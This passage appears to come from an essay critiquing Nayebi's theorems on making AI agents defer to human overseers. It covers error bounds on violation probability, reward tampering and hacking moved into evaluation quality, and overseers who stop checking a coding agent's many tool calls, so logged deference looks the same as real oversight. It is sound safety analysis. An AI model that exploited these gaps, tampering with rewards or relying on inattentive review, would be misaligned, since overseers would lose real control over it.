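One objection is that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, since the assistant waits because waiting earns the largest reward. The one-move game also leaves out tampering, on which much of the argument against ordinary rewards relied. Nayebi partly answers these objections with another theorem, about agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation when the scores and the planning are slightly wrong.

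Such a limit is useful only if the errors are small. For one move, the probability of a violation is at most C × ε, where ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the total score, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 11, so guaranteeing a violation rate below 1% requires ε to be below 0.0009, on a score to which deference alone contributes up to 34 points. Wider gaps reduce C, but they also magnify any error in the heavily weighted scores. Because the formula uses the largest error in any situation, one type of harm missing from the learned scores can make the guarantee worthless.

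Nayebi accepts that learning accurate scores is the remaining difficulty, and describes this as moving the risk of reward hacking into the quality of evaluation. That is an improvement if evaluators can recognise deference more easily than good work. It is easy to log whether an agent waited for approval, but checking whether it told the truth or had a low impact is about as hard as checking whether it did the task.

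Another objection is that the benefit depends partly on the human overseer. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an obedient assistant can still do more harm than good. The proposed scores are beneficial on average only if switching off does no harm on average and the overseer is vigilant, rejecting every action that looks worse than doing nothing. Someone who has to approve hundreds of tool calls from a coding agent will probably stop reading them. The agent would still defer every time, so the log would look the same as if the person had checked every call.
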